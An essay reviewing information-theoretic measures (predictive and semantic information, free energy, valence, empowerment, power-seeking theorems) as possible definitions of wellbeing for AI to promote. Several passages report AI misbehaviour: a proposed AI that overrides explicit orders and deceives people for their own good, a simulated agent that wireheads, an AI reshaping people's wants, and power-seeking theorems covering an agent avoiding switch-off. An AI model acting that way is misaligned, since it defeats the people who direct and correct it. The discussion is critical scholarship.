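Most of the robot experiments come from a group at the Max Planck Institute for Mathematics in the Sciences in Leipzig. The group wanted robots to explore what their bodies could do before anyone gave them a task, much as infants babble and wave their limbs. In 2008, Ralf Der and colleagues measured the predictive information of a chain of five robots under various fixed controllers and found that it was high at the settings where the robots coordinated well. Nihat Ay and colleagues used a restricted model of the world to derive a rule by which a robot could increase its predictive information.

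Zahedi, Ay and Der (2009), in *Higher coordination with less control*, removed that restriction and tested the new rule in simulation. They put either a single two-wheeled robot or a chain of three or five, hinged together, in an empty arena eight metres square. Each robot could sense only the speed of its own wheels, sorted into four ranges. In some configurations one controller drove both wheels of a robot, and in others each wheel had its own. The controllers could affect one another only through the pull of the chain.

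Predictive information rose in all six configurations. Chains with a separate controller for each wheel travelled in long continuous paths and covered the arena fastest, and the chain of five did better than the chain of three. A chain moves only if most of its robots pull the same way. In the chain of three, each controller had about a 0.4 probability of switching direction at a given moment, but reversing the chain took about four controllers switching together. That had a probability of about 0.4⁴, or less than 3%, so the chain usually kept going.

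However, the setup with the highest score, a single robot with separate wheel controllers, took much longer to explore than the corresponding chain of five. It reached 1.80 of a possible 2 bits, against 0.84 for the chain. The robot mostly alternated each wheel between two speeds and occasionally changed direction. A high score requires only that the speed vary and that the previous speed predict it, and this behaviour met both conditions almost fully. Zahedi and colleagues caution that one cannot tell from a rise in predictive information how a robot's behaviour has changed.

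They also used only the one-step version of the measure, because no robot can sample its entire past and future. This approximation can miss all the information the past holds about the future. For example, in the repeating sequence 0, 0, 1, 1, a zero and a one follow each symbol equally often, so the one-step score is zero. But a longer stretch of the past reveals the position in the cycle, which gives 2 bits of information about the future.

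In *Information driven self-organization of complex robotic behaviors*, Martius, Der and Ay (2013) wanted robots whose behaviour would keep changing, so a measure averaged over the long run was unsuitable. They used time-local predictive information, which starts from the robot's state a moment earlier and covered only two steps in the experiments. One simulated robot was a flexible ring with 18 joints, each with its own single-neuron controller. Once the controllers updated fast enough, the ring began to roll. It climbed over obstacles or turned back from them, and stopped when the researchers switched the updating off.

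The other robot, a humanoid with 17 joints, could sense only its joint angles. Martius and colleagues left it for 40 minutes at a time on flat ground, hanging from an elastic rope, attached to a high bar or stuck in a narrow pit. It went through a series of coordinated movements that depended on its surroundings, and never settled into a final one.

The restlessness comes partly from the method. To get a workable rule, Martius and colleagues assumed that the controller did not affect the unpredictable part of the sensor signal. The rule could then raise predictive information only by increasing the signal's variety, which it does by amplifying small disturbances. The experiments therefore show that a rule derived from predictive information can produce varied and coordinated movement, but not that every robot with high predictive information will behave like this.

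Zahedi, Martius and Ay (2013) tested whether such a drive helps an agent achieve its goals. In *Linear combination of one-step predictive information with an external reward*, they added predictive information to the reward as a bonus in three simulated tasks. In the hardest, a six-legged robot had to climb out of a walled pen and received no task reward until it was outside. With the highest wall, the bonus cut the training needed from about 5,000 rounds to about 1,000. But once performance had levelled off, robots with the bonus did no better than robots without it, and sometimes did worse. In ordinary walking, the bonus made no noticeable difference.

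The remaining task, swinging up a pole and balancing it, conflicts with the bonus because a balanced pole hardly varies. The bonus sped up early learning, but its overall benefit was not significant. Zahedi and colleagues do not generally recommend adding predictive information to a reward in this way. Rewarding variety alone worked at least as well in all three tasks. The conflict in the pole task seems important for wellbeing too, since raising a person's score may require them to give up a situation they want to keep.

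The measure also does not depend on what the regularities are. *Human Perception of Intrinsically Motivated Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction* (2020) notes that a robot driven by predictive information compares sensor channels that have no predefined meaning. A regular pattern of injuries can therefore score the same as a regular pattern of meals.

Among researchers who work with predictive information, Chen and Prokopenko come closest to making a claim about welfare. They class predictive information as an "intrinsic utility", meaning a benefit that a system gains from its own organisation, independently of external rewards. But their aim is to explain why collectives such as flocks and ant colonies organise themselves as they do, and they apply the same term to their grid of magnets. They do not argue that the benefit makes a flock or a magnet better off in the sense that philosophers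 of wellbeing mean.

### Semantic information

Predictive information counts every regularity, whether or not it matters to the agent. In *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018) count only the information a system needs about its environment to keep existing. They call this semantic information and calculate it as follows.

1. Divide the world into a system and its environment. Choose a timescale, and the probabilities of the states in which the two start.
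2. Choose a viability function, a number for how far the system still exists at the end of that time.
3. Measure the mutual information between the system and the environment at the start.
4. Scramble it by pairing systems with environments at random, and let events run their course. The resulting fall in viability is the value of the information.
5. Scramble only part of it, by merging some states of the environment so that the system cannot tell them apart. Of all the partial scrambles that leave viability unchanged, find the one that keeps the fewest bits. Those bits are the semantic information.

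Rocks swapped between fields last just as long as before, so the value of their information is very low. The same is true of hurricanes moved to other stretches of warm ocean. But a bird that has hidden its winter food is more likely to die if it is moved to an unfamiliar forest, because it cannot find its stores.

In Kolchinsky and Wolpert's worked example, food is equally likely to be in any of five places in a row. An agent in the middle place knows where the food is, so it starts with log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, of information about the food. It can eat food within one place of itself, so it doesn't need to distinguish places 2, 3 and 4. Merging them leaves three possibilities with probabilities of 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5, whose entropy is 1.37 bits. This is the semantic information, and the other 0.95 bits don't affect the agent's survival.

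The same method works for information that a system acquires over time, as when a bacterium repeatedly senses the direction of food. The researcher scrambles the flow of information into the system at each step. *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents* (Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues, 2023) does this for a simulated forager that burns fuel, heads for any food it detects and dies when the fuel runs out. The paper uses the forager's expected lifetime as the viability function and adds random error to the direction in which the forager sets off.

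A sensor that is off by up to 45 degrees either way gives the forager 2 bits about the direction of the food. Each halving of the error adds another bit, so a perfect sensor would supply infinitely many. Sowinski and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations at each of 200 levels of error. Errors up to a threshold had little or no effect on how long the forager lived, but larger errors shortened its life sharply. The forager therefore needs only a limited number of bits. *The Physics of Life* (2025) reviews this result and describes proposed experiments in a flow reactor and in synthetic cells.

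Semantic information is a clearly better starting point for a theory of wellbeing than predictive information, because it includes a standard by which information can help or harm the system. That standard is persistence, so using it to measure wellbeing assumes that persisting is good for the system. Kolchinsky and Wolpert argue that continued existence is almost always necessary for achieving any other goal. That is plausible, but it makes survival valuable as a means to those other goals. People can survive in constant pain, and some knowingly give up their lives for their children.

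The viability function is also only loosely connected to survival. Kolchinsky and Wolpert measure viability as the negative entropy of the system's state, so it is high when the system is likely to be in one of a few states. They reason that very few arrangements of a bacterium's atoms make a living bacterium, so a system whose state is very uncertain is unlikely to be alive. But they acknowledge that low entropy does not guarantee that a system is alive, or even that it is still the same kind of thing, since a human and a rhinoceros both have low entropy.

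They also stress that the scientist chooses the viability function. Sowinski and colleagues, by contrast, call theirs endogenous, meaning that it comes from the system itself and not from an outside goal. The forager's own behaviour and surroundings do determine how long it lives, but the researchers chose lifespan as the measure of viability. They could have chosen another, such as how much of its world the forager explored.

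Even if survival is good for the system, an AI should not simply maximize the amount of semantic information. The amount includes bits that lower viability as well as bits that raise it. A mutant bacterium that senses food and swims away from it has semantic information, although it would do better without it. This harm shows up only in the value of the information, from step 4, which is negative. The amount can also fall as life becomes safer. If the food in the five-place example were always within reach, the agent would survive without knowing where it was, and its semantic information would be zero.

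Kolchinsky and Wolpert do not present either number as a measure of welfare. They suggest using semantic information to define autonomous agency, so that a system with more of it counts as more of an agent. They also suggest that a high level of semantic information is necessary for life, though perhaps not sufficient.

### Perception as a limit on "value"

Qian (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Value*, connects information with something that sounds much more like welfare. According to the central theorem, perceiving the world can raise the rate at which an agent creates value by at most the mutual information between the state of the world, X, and what the agent perceives, Y:

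ΔG ≤ I(X;Y).

But "value" here means only the rate at which an agent turns a limited resource, such as energy or computing power, into progress towards its goal. Qian deliberately leaves out morality, price and human preference.

Qian acknowledges that the theorem is a generalized form of Kelly betting, a 1956 result about how fast a gambler can grow a stake. Suppose a gambler splits all their money between heads and tails on each toss of a fair coin, at even odds. Before each toss they get a tip that is right nine times in ten, and so carries 0.53 bits of information about the outcome. Growth is the average logarithm of the factor by which each toss multiplies their money.

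| Share of the money on the side tipped | Average growth per toss |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 bits |
| 90% | 0.53 bits |
| 99% | 0.32 bits |
| 99.9% | 0.00 bits |
| 99.99% | −0.33 bits |

The best split matches the reliability of the tip and makes the money grow by a factor of about 1.44 per toss in the long run. Other splits waste some of the information, and a gambler who is overconfident enough loses money even with an excellent tip. Better perception therefore raises the maximum growth rate but does not ensure that the agent reaches it.

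Qian also tested the relationship on language models across four kinds of task, including reasoning and coding. Growth rose by about 0.95 units for each extra unit of mutual information, close to the theorem's one-for-one relationship. However, the theory assumes diminishing returns and does not cover goals with a threshold or goals that an agent can fully satisfy. That excludes much of what people want, such as passing an exam or having enough to eat.

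Within those limits, the bound applies to any goal. A burglar who learns which houses are empty can create value in Qian's sense, and so can a doctor who reads a scan. Qian points out that an agent can correct its beliefs by checking them against reality, but reality contains no fact about what the agent ought to value.

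## Measuring surprise: free energy and felt experience

Qian's theorem takes an agent's goals as given. Theories based on free energy include the goals in the agent's model of the world, so one number can measure both how well the agent understands its situation and how well the situation suits it. The neuroscientist Karl Friston developed this approach, called active inference, in the 2000s. According to the theory, an agent reduces its free energy by changing its beliefs to fit what it observes and by acting so that what it observes fits its beliefs.

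### From surprise to free energy

The surprise of an observation o is −log₂ p(o), where p(o) is the probability that the agent's model gives it. Computing p(o) exactly means adding up every way the world could have produced the observation, which is impractical for most realistic models. The agent can instead use a belief q(s) about the hidden state s of the world and compute the variational free energy:

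F = Σ q(s) log₂ [q(s) / p(o,s)].

Here p(o,s) is the probability, under the model, of the state and the observation together. It equals p(s|o) × p(o), so the formula splits into two parts:

F = Σ q(s) log₂ [q(s) / p(s|o)] − log₂ p(o).

The last term is the surprise. The sum before it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the agent's belief is from the belief it should hold, given its model and the observation. The divergence is zero when the two beliefs match and positive otherwise, so free energy is never lower than surprise.

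In the earlier example of the faulty switch, the lamp matches the switch's position nine times in ten. An onlooker who cannot see the switch considers both positions equally likely, and then sees that the lamp is on. Under the onlooker's model, this had a probability of 0.5, so the surprise is 1 bit. The correct probability that the switch is at "on" is now 0.9.

| Onlooker's belief that the switch is at "on" | Error of inference | Surprise | Free energy |
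|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.54 bits | 1 bit | 3.54 bits |
| 50% | 0.74 bits | 1 bit | 1.74 bits |
| 90% | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 99% | 0.10 bits | 1 bit | 1.10 bits |

Better inference can lower the free energy only to 1 bit. To lower it further, the onlooker has to change the model or see something else.

*Emotional Valence and the Free-Energy Principle* (Joffily and Coricelli, 2013) also expresses free energy as complexity minus accuracy. Complexity is how far the agent's belief has moved, and accuracy is how well the new belief accounts for the observation. When the onlooker's belief moves from 50% to 90%, the complexity is 0.53 bits. The misfit, or negative accuracy, is 0.47 bits because the lamp sometimes doesn't follow the switch, so the free energy is again 1 bit. Action affects only the accuracy, so an agent that acts to lower its free energy seeks observations it already expects.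 Researchers in this field usually work in nats, which use natural logarithms. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

### Expected free energy

An agent that is deciding what to do has no observation yet, so it has to score each plan by what would probably follow. *From Representation to Enactment* (2025) gives a formula for this expected free energy that adds a risk term to an ambiguity term:

G = D[q(o) ‖ p(o)] + Σ q(s) H[p(o|s)].

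D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between q(o), the outcomes the agent predicts under the plan, and p(o), the outcomes that are normal for it under its model. The distribution p(o) represents the agent's preferences. Ambiguity is the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain even if the agent knew the state of the world.

Suppose a hungry person's model gives a probability of 0.9 to having dinner and 0.1 to going without.

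| Plan | Chance of dinner | Risk | Ambiguity | Expected free energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home with an empty fridge | 0% | 3.32 bits | 0 bits | 3.32 bits |
| Go to a café that always serves | 100% | 0.15 bits | 0 bits | 0.15 bits |
| Go to a stall that opens nine days in ten | 90% | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Order a delivery that goes astray at random one time in ten | 90% | 0 bits | 0.47 bits | 0.47 bits |

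The stall has no ambiguity because the person is only unsure whether it is open, and going there will settle that. It scores better than the café, even though the café guarantees dinner, because risk is lowest when the predicted outcomes match the preferred probabilities, not necessarily when the preferred outcome is as likely as possible. A stronger preference for dinner reverses the order. If the model gives dinner a preferred probability of 0.999, the café scores 0.001 bits and the stall 0.53.

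*A computational neuroscience perspective on subjective wellbeing within the active inference framework* (Smith, Varshney and colleagues, 2022) describes a general pattern in which agents with weak preferences gather information for longer than they need to, while agents with very strong preferences pursue reward before they have explored.

### Wellbeing as evidence for a model

*Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* equates an agent's wellbeing with the log evidence for the agent's model. The data come from the agent's internal states and its boundary with the world, called a Markov blanket. On this definition, harm is surprise, or in practice free energy.

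Da Costa and colleagues use the definition to sketch a version of Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, under which a robot may not injure a human being or allow one to come to harm. Their AI would infer a person's model of the world from what the person observes and does, and use that model to estimate the person's free energy, which the AI would prefer to be low. The AI would also have a reason to ask the person questions, because ambiguity counts against a plan. With several people, it could apply the same preference to each independently, though Da Costa and colleagues regard that choice as a complex ethical and societal question.

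They also acknowledge that the AI would do whatever made a person better off by this measure, even against explicit orders, so they suggest limiting its powers until it understands people well enough. They add that it might deceive people for their own good, and that it could miss harms a person cannot foresee because it would look only as far ahead as the person does. Nobody has yet built an AI that can represent other agents' models in the way the proposal requires.

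A more basic difficulty is that the definition, taken literally, can count a night without pain as more harmful than a night with it. Suppose someone with chronic pain expects pain tonight with probability 0.9. The surprise is 0.15 bits if the pain comes and 3.32 bits if it doesn't. Pain-free nights become less surprising only as the person's expectations change, which can take a long time. Suppose they estimate the probability of pain as the fraction of remembered nights that were painful, starting with nine out of ten. If the pain then stops for good, the surprise is 3.32 bits on the first pain-free night and 1 bit on the ninth. It does not fall to 0.15 bits, the score of the original painful night, until the eighty-first.

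Smith and colleagues conclude that low variational free energy is neither necessary nor sufficient for a person to report high wellbeing. In some circumstances, the belief that best minimizes prediction error may be that one is worthless. Exhaustion is a large bodily prediction error, but someone who values hard work may come home exhausted and think better of themselves because of it.

### Preferences written as probabilities

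Defenders can reply that 0.9 is the wrong probability to use. In active inference, an agent's model also describes how things should go for the agent. Pain may count as abnormal in a person's model even when they forecast it. If the model gives pain a probability of 0.01 in this sense, a painful night has a surprise of 6.64 bits and a pain-free night 0.01 bits, so the worse night correctly has the higher surprise.

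This reply requires two probabilities for the same event, a forecast of 0.9 and a preference of 0.01. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* finds that when the model leaves out preferences, the state with the lowest free energy is the one in which the agent's beliefs best fit the world. Adding preferences changes this to a state in which the world also matches what the agent prefers.

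In the pain example, the ranking comes entirely from the preference entered into the formula. One can write any ranking of a finite set of outcomes in this form by giving each outcome a score u and making its probability proportional to 2ᵘ. The log probability of each outcome then equals its score minus a constant, so an agent that maximizes log evidence also maximizes the score. Da Costa and colleagues note that log probabilities can be read as rewards. If an evaluator entered a preference for pain, the formula would rank painful nights above pain-free ones. The definition is therefore something like a desire theory of wellbeing in different notation, and it has the same problem, that of the mathematician who wants only to count blades of grass.

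Information theory still helps predict what an agent will do, because expected free energy puts the value of gaining information on the same scale as the value of getting what the agent prefers. But this scale does not determine which outcomes are good for the agent.

Preferences can also weaken under pressure. Smith and colleagues discuss a model of why some people stop showing stress responses to a recurring stressor. When no action lowers expected free energy, the last resort is to weaken the preference. The stress subsides, but the person no longer expects anything better and may stay in an unhealthy relationship, for example. An AI that changed a person's expectations could lower their score in the same way.

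### Adding up free energy across agents

Lerma and Peñaloza (2025), in *NAEL*, propose that an AI should reduce free energy for everyone its actions affect. The name stands for Non-Anthropocentric Ethical Logic. The AI discards actions that its ethical rules forbid, and from the rest it chooses the one with the lowest global expected free energy:

G = Σᵢ E[Fᵢ] + F(environment).

The sum has one term for each agent, human or not, and the last term covers ecological uncertainty.

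In their example, an AI distributes water during a drought to two communities and a wildlife sanctuary. It can give the communities 70% and 30% and the sanctuary nothing, or the communities 40% each and the sanctuary 20%. Lerma and Peñaloza suggest that the second option may have the lower total in the long term because it preserves biodiversity. They do not calculate either total, so the example illustrates the proposal but does not test it. The AI's model also includes a function that can weight the communities' survival and ecological balance, and whoever sets those weights determines much of the result.

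Without such weights, minimizing the sum can favour the wrong people. Suppose one community is used to having water nine days in ten and another only one day in ten, and each expects this to continue. A dry day adds 3.32 bits to the sum in the first community and 0.15 bits in the second, so an AI that minimized the sum would send the water to the first. Lerma and Peñaloza also allow the AI to give a community less priority when the data about it are uncertain, which could penalize places that have not been surveyed properly.

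### The dark-room problem

Creatures don't find a dark, silent room and stay there, as it seems they should if they act to minimize surprise. *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, a review of the book of that name, quotes the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's conclusion that "there's more to life" than reducing surprise.

*The Problems with Prediction* divides the objection into three questions: why the agent does not avoid stimulation altogether, why it plays, explores and takes advantage of windfalls, and whether a theory that can explain all this still has any empirical content.

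The usual reply to the question about stimulation is that surprise is relative to a model. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* treats the problem as a misunderstanding of the word "surprise". For example, evolution has given people a strong prior expectation of not being dehydrated, so someone who stayed in the dark room would soon have very surprising sensations. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* notes that a bat, however, might expect to be in a dark room.

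Windfalls are harder to explain. The psychologists Samuel Gershman and Nathaniel Daw asked whether someone who has always been poor should refuse a winning lottery ticket, since wealth would be an improbable state for them. *The Problems with Prediction* suggests that a deeper expectation, such as having enough to eat, could outweigh the expectation of staying poor. When the dispute revived in 2020, some defenders argued that agents leave the dark room because they are optimistic about finding information and reward outside. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* objects that an agent who sought out the room would be "optimistic" in the same sense.

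Each of these answers adds a prior that produces the behaviour in question. Chris Thornton objected that if theorists can choose any model, the hypothesis becomes "true by definition". Friston agreed and said the tautology was deliberate, because the principle only characterizes biological systems that exist. Defenders compare the principle to natural selection, which also looks partly true by definition but has been very fruitful.

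The appeal to evolved priors is reasonable as an account of behaviour, but as an account of wellbeing it makes the dark room bad only for someone whose model gives it a low probability. A prisoner who gets regular meals and has adapted to years of solitary confinement may find every day unsurprising. A defender could argue that isolation still violates some deep human expectation, which may be true, but the evaluator would probably choose a prior that includes that expectation because they already believe isolation is bad for people.

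### Valence as falling free energy

Joffily and Coricelli link feelings to changes in free energy, not to its level:

valence = −dF/dt.

An agent feels good while its free energy is falling and bad while it is rising. If free energy is constant, valence is neutral, even if the level is high. Joffily and Coricelli distinguish several emotions by whether the change is speeding up or slowing down.

| Free energy | Change speeding up | Change slowing down |
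|---|---|---|
| Falling | Hope | Happiness |
| Rising | Fear | Unhappiness |

Relief comes when free energy starts to fall after rising, and disappointment when it starts to rise after falling. The account fits jokes and magic tricks quite well, since the greatest pleasure comes when a puzzling event suddenly makes sense.

The theory fits pleasant surprises less well. If an old friend who lives far away appears at the door, free energy should rise, yet most people would be delighted. Joffily and Coricelli answer that the brain's model has many levels. The visit violates expectations about where the friend is, but it fulfils a more abstract expectation of being close to people one loves. Similarly, a pedestrian who sees a cyclist about to hit them has correctly predicted the bicycle's path, but the collision violates their expectation of walking safely. These explanations are plausible, but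 a theorist who can assign expectations to levels after learning what someone felt can explain almost any feeling. Joffily and Coricelli acknowledge this worry about falsifiability and recommend testing the theory with one model at a time.

Their own evidence comes from simulations in which two artificial agents saw 320 outcomes from a slot machine. Its odds were stable at first, then reversed every 20 plays, then became stable again. One agent explicitly estimated how changeable the odds were. The other instead became less certain of its beliefs whenever its valence was negative, which made it learn faster. The second agent adapted about as well as the first with a simpler model. This suggests that such a signal would be useful for learning, but it doesn't show that anyone feels it.

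The rate is also an odd measure of how well a life goes. Adding up valence over any period gives the free energy at the start minus the free energy at the end. A joyful year and a miserable one therefore get the same total if they start and end with the same free energy. Severe pain that never changes gets a neutral score. Joffily and Coricelli offer the rate as a theory of emotion, separate from value, which they tie to low free energy itself.

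Later accounts modify the rate-based definition or extend it to longer periods. *Teleology-Driven Affective Computing* (2025), a proposal for AI that supports lasting wellbeing, describes valence as positive when errors shrink faster than expected and negative when they shrink more slowly. By this definition, constant pain can feel bad because the person expected relief, but the score returns to neutral once they stop expecting it. *The Predictive Dynamics of Happiness and Well-Being* (Miller, Rietveld and Kiverstein, 2021) links momentary happiness to success in reducing errors in a particular task, and longer-term wellbeing to how well a person manages uncertainty across the parts of their life.

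*How mood tunes prediction* proposes that a person's overall sense of how things are going reflects how they expect their free energy to change. *Geometric Hyperscanning of Affect under Active Inference* (2025) carries part of each moment's valence into the next, so that a feeling fades gradually. It also ties valence to how coherent a person's model of themselves is.

Mike Johnson of the Qualia Research Institute hoped that research on valence would produce an exact information-theoretic definition of pleasure. If pleasure is an important part of what people value, such a definition would make it much easier to specify what an AI should maximize and would help people check an AI's plans. *Affective Valence as the Interoceptive Rate of Change of Jacobian Scale* (Balduzzi, 2026) proposes an exact formula for valence, though not one based on free energy. A system's responsiveness is how strongly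 its actions, including the firing of its neurons, depend on its own parameters, and it falls to zero at death. Valence is the rate at which the logarithm of responsiveness changes, counting only changes that reach the system through internal signals such as hunger or pain.

Suppose responsiveness is proportional to a person's energy reserves and internal signals carry the whole change. A meal that raises the reserves from 10% to 20% then adds 1 bit, while one that raises them from 80% to 90% adds only 0.17 bits. This would explain why food tastes better to a hungry person. The restriction to internal signals would explain why a stroke can destroy brain tissue painlessly, while a missing limb can hurt. But Balduzzi's measure is a rate of change, so a person who remains steadily close to death has a valence of about zero. When Balduzzi's simulated body learned to maximize its own responsiveness,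 it became a wirehead, a system that manipulates its own signals instead of improving its condition.

### Tests on people

In 2022, Smith and colleagues reported that nobody had tested whether people with lower free energy have higher subjective wellbeing. They cite two studies that used participants' choices in a task to estimate a related quantity, a person's confidence that their model can guide their actions. As the theory predicts, this confidence was related to how anxious and uncertain participants said they felt.

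Blain and Rutledge (2020), in *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, asked 75 people to bet repeatedly on one of two racing cars and to learn from the results which car was better. In a stable version, the better car won 80% of the time. In a volatile version, the cars swapped odds of winning every 20 races. Participants rated their current happiness every three or four races.

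| | Stable version | Volatile version |
|---|---|---|
| Average happiness | 55.0 | 49.5 |
| Happiness after a win | 63.8 | 61.9 |
| Happiness after a loss | 34.5 | 33.6 |

People were happier when the world was more predictable, as a surprise-based theory would suggest. But they also made better choices in the stable version, which may explain part of the difference. Winning or losing affected their happiness much more than stability did.

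Blain and Rutledge then modelled how each person's happiness rose and fell. The best model used the person's estimate of their car's chance of winning and the prediction error, which is the outcome (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) minus that estimate. It explained on average 58% of the variation in happiness in the stable version and 62% in the volatile one. Errors about winning predicted happiness better than errors about the size of the prize, which were irrelevant to learning.

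This supports the idea that feelings follow learning, but it counts against surprise as the measure, because prediction errors here have a sign and surprise does not. Someone who gives their car a 20% chance of winning has an error of +0.8 if it wins, while someone who gives it an 80% chance has an error of −0.8 if it loses. Both results had a probability of 0.2, so both have a surprise of 2.32 bits, but the win raises happiness and the loss lowers it. A defender could add a prior that favours winning, but the measure would then depend on preferences again.

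Other people's rewards also affect momentary happiness. In two experiments reported in *Contributions of insula and superior temporal sulcus to interpersonal guilt and responsibility*, participants' own rewards explained 16% and 20% of the variation in their happiness ratings, and a partner's rewards explained 5% and 6%. All these ratings concern feelings during short tasks, so they provide little evidence about how well someone's life is going.

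### Four situations compared

We can compare the measures by considering four people. The first walks across a field of 100 by 100 cells, each with its own view. At every step, this person stays put or moves one cell north, south, east or west, each with equal probability. The second watches a film of someone else's walk across the same field and has no controls. The third watches a screen that shows one of the 10,000 views at random at each step. The fourth sits in a silent, sealed room where nothing changes. The table gives each measure for one step ahead, with surprise averaged for someone who has learned the pattern and knows the present view. Higher empowerment, higher predictive information and lower surprise rank as better.

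| Situation | Empowerment | Predictive information | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent sealed room | Joint last (0 bits) | Joint last (0 bits) | First (0 bits) |
| Open field | First (2.3 bits) | Joint first (11.0 bits) | Joint second (2.3 bits) |
| Random noise | Joint last (0 bits) | Joint last (0 bits) | Last (13.3 bits) |
| Film without controls | Joint last (0 bits) | Joint first (11.0 bits) | Joint second (2.3 bits) |

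Only empowerment distinguishes walking across the field from watching a film of someone else doing it, but it gives the film, the noise and the sealed room the same score. Predictive information separates the film from the noise, but treats the noise and the sealed room alike. Surprise ranks the sealed room above everything else. The measures disagree for a similar reason in the grid of magnets that Chen and Prokopenko studied. Once the magnets line up strongly, the effect of flipping is clearly detectable at each magnet, but hardly anything changes, so there is little variety to predict.

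The surprise column also depends on what the evaluator puts into the model. A walker who has already chosen the next step knows what they will see, so their surprise is zero and the field ties with the sealed room. If the model instead includes a preference that gives being in a sealed room a one-in-a-thousand probability, the room's surprise rises to about 10 bits and the room drops from first place to third.

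## Testing the measures against what people value

Empowerment was the only measure that ranked walking across a field above watching a film of someone else doing it. This ranking fits a common feeling that doing something matters more than watching it. Empowerment also has the most developed defence as a guide to what people want, so most of the arguments and evidence concern it.

### Cannell's argument for empowering people

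Jacob Cannell, who writes online about AI and neuroscience, argued in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022) that a safe AI would not need a detailed model of human values, because it could simply make people more powerful.

1. A person's values give each future moment a score. The person adds up these scores, and each step of delay multiplies a score by a discount factor β between 0 and 1.
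2. For someone far-sighted, whose β is close to 1, the best plan for almost any values starts with gaining control over the future, for example through health, knowledge, money and allies.
3. A plan that maximizes the person's power therefore starts in much the same way as a plan that maximizes their values, and the two converge as β approaches 1.
4. Any very capable AI will learn models of itself and of other agents, and will need a workable estimate of its own empowerment to pursue its goals.
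5. Its designers can point that estimate at people instead of at the AI.

Suppose someone can do an activity they value at 1 unit a year, starting now, or train for five years and then get 2 units from it every year after that. Training is better if 2β⁵ > 1, which requires a β above 0.87. An adviser could work this out without knowing whether the activity was playing the violin or treating patients. But they would need to know β, since someone with a β of 0.8 would lose about a third of the total value by training.

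Cannell concedes three limits. People are partly altruistic, so an AI that raised only one person's influence would miss part of what that person wants. People also discount the future, so empowerment approximates only the long-term part of their values. Cannell worries least about this limit, because short-term wants seem the easiest for an AI to learn directly. Finally, it is not clear how to combine the empowerment of many people, though Cannell suggests that an AI might support every agent in proportion to the evidence that it is an agent.

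### What the power-seeking theorems prove

The claim that control serves almost any values has some mathematical support. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved theorems about agents that act optimally in a finite world. They define the power of a state s by how well an agent could do from there, on average over many possible goals:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s) − R(s)].

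A goal is a reward function R, which gives every state a score. V*(s) is the largest total discounted reward the agent could collect from s onwards, γ is the agent's discount factor, and E is the average over goals. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over where it already is. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step.

Suppose an agent can move to any of m states in one step and stay there, and each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. The agent will choose the best state, whose reward averages m/(m + 1).

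| States within reach | POWER | One-step empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 bits |
| 2 | 0.67 | 1 bit |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.58 bits |
| 10 | 0.91 | 3.32 bits |
| 100 | 0.99 | 6.64 bits |

Both measures rise with the number of options, but POWER levels off. Going from 10 states to 100 doubles the agent's empowerment but improves its average result by 9%. An AI that maximized a person's empowerment could therefore keep adding options long after new ones had almost stopped helping with a typical goal.

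To show that power is useful for most goals, Turner and colleagues take a goal and rearrange which states get which rewards. Suppose an agent can either switch itself off or stay on, and staying on lets it choose between two further states. A goal gives these three outcomes the scores 3, 2 and 1 in some order. Two of the six possible orders give the off state the highest score, and staying on is better under the other four. More generally, they prove that if the options after one action include a copy of the options after another, then at least half of the rearrangements of any goal make the first action at least as good as the second.

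Turner and colleagues caution that real agents rarely act optimally or see the whole state of the world. Their analysis also counts each rearrangement equally, although some goals may be much more likely than others. Even in their setting, seeking power can be a mistake. In one example, an action leads to more POWER than the alternative (0.75 against 0.67) but is optimal for only a third of randomly drawn goals, because it is a detour for the rest.

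The assumption of optimal action matters especially for people, because they often don't know which action is best. Turner and colleagues note that some course of action would lead you to choose a winning lottery ticket, but it seems wrong to say that you have the power to win. Cannell similarly notes, in discussing empowerment, that some string of characters you could type now would give you billions of dollars in cryptocurrency. Turner and colleagues therefore offer a second version of their measure, which uses the best plan the agent knows about.

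Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that agents act on their own values, not on rearrangements of them. Thorstad is criticizing predictions about dangerous AI, but the objection applies at least as well to welfare. Someone who most wants to stay in the village where they were born gains nothing from the fact that most rearrangements of that wish would lead them elsewhere. Thorstad also distinguishes what would help an agent from what it will pursue. Money would help most people with many of their goals, but they wouldn't rob a bank to get it, because they also value fairness and other people's welfare.

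In another example, Thorstad replaces the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of connected states that an agent can never leave. Each state is a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most goals favour going there. One could accept this and use Dreamland to make AI systems harmless. Or one could reply that a sensible agent would see that the states are much alike, but then we can predict little about what the agent will do from the number of states. Empowerment has the same problem, since an agent that could move freely around Dreamland would score very highly.

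Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more favourable to the idea. Tarsney models an agent's future as a tree of choices and chance events and shows that power, on several definitions, is useful for most goals. But no measure that is useful in this way can rank every pair of options without information about what the agent wants. For example, it may not be able to rank a job with more money against one with more free time. Empowerment gives every option a number and so ranks every pair, so some of its rankings must go beyond what most goals support. Tarsney adds that the idea predicts behaviour better when an agent could gain absolute or nearly absolute power, but people rarely face such choices.

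### Fun as an end in itself

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes replied to Cannell that people want to have fun and avoid suffering as ends in themselves, so an AI that wanted only to empower them would want something different for them from what they want for themselves. His longer critique, *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety* (Byrnes, 2022), uses T for the things humanity ultimately wants, such as truth, beauty, friendship and fun, and P for the power it would gather to get them. At some point people have to use up some P to get T, as when they spend their savings. An AI that always wants people to be powerful later will always prefer that they put this off. It would also have a reason to change people so that they no longer wanted T.

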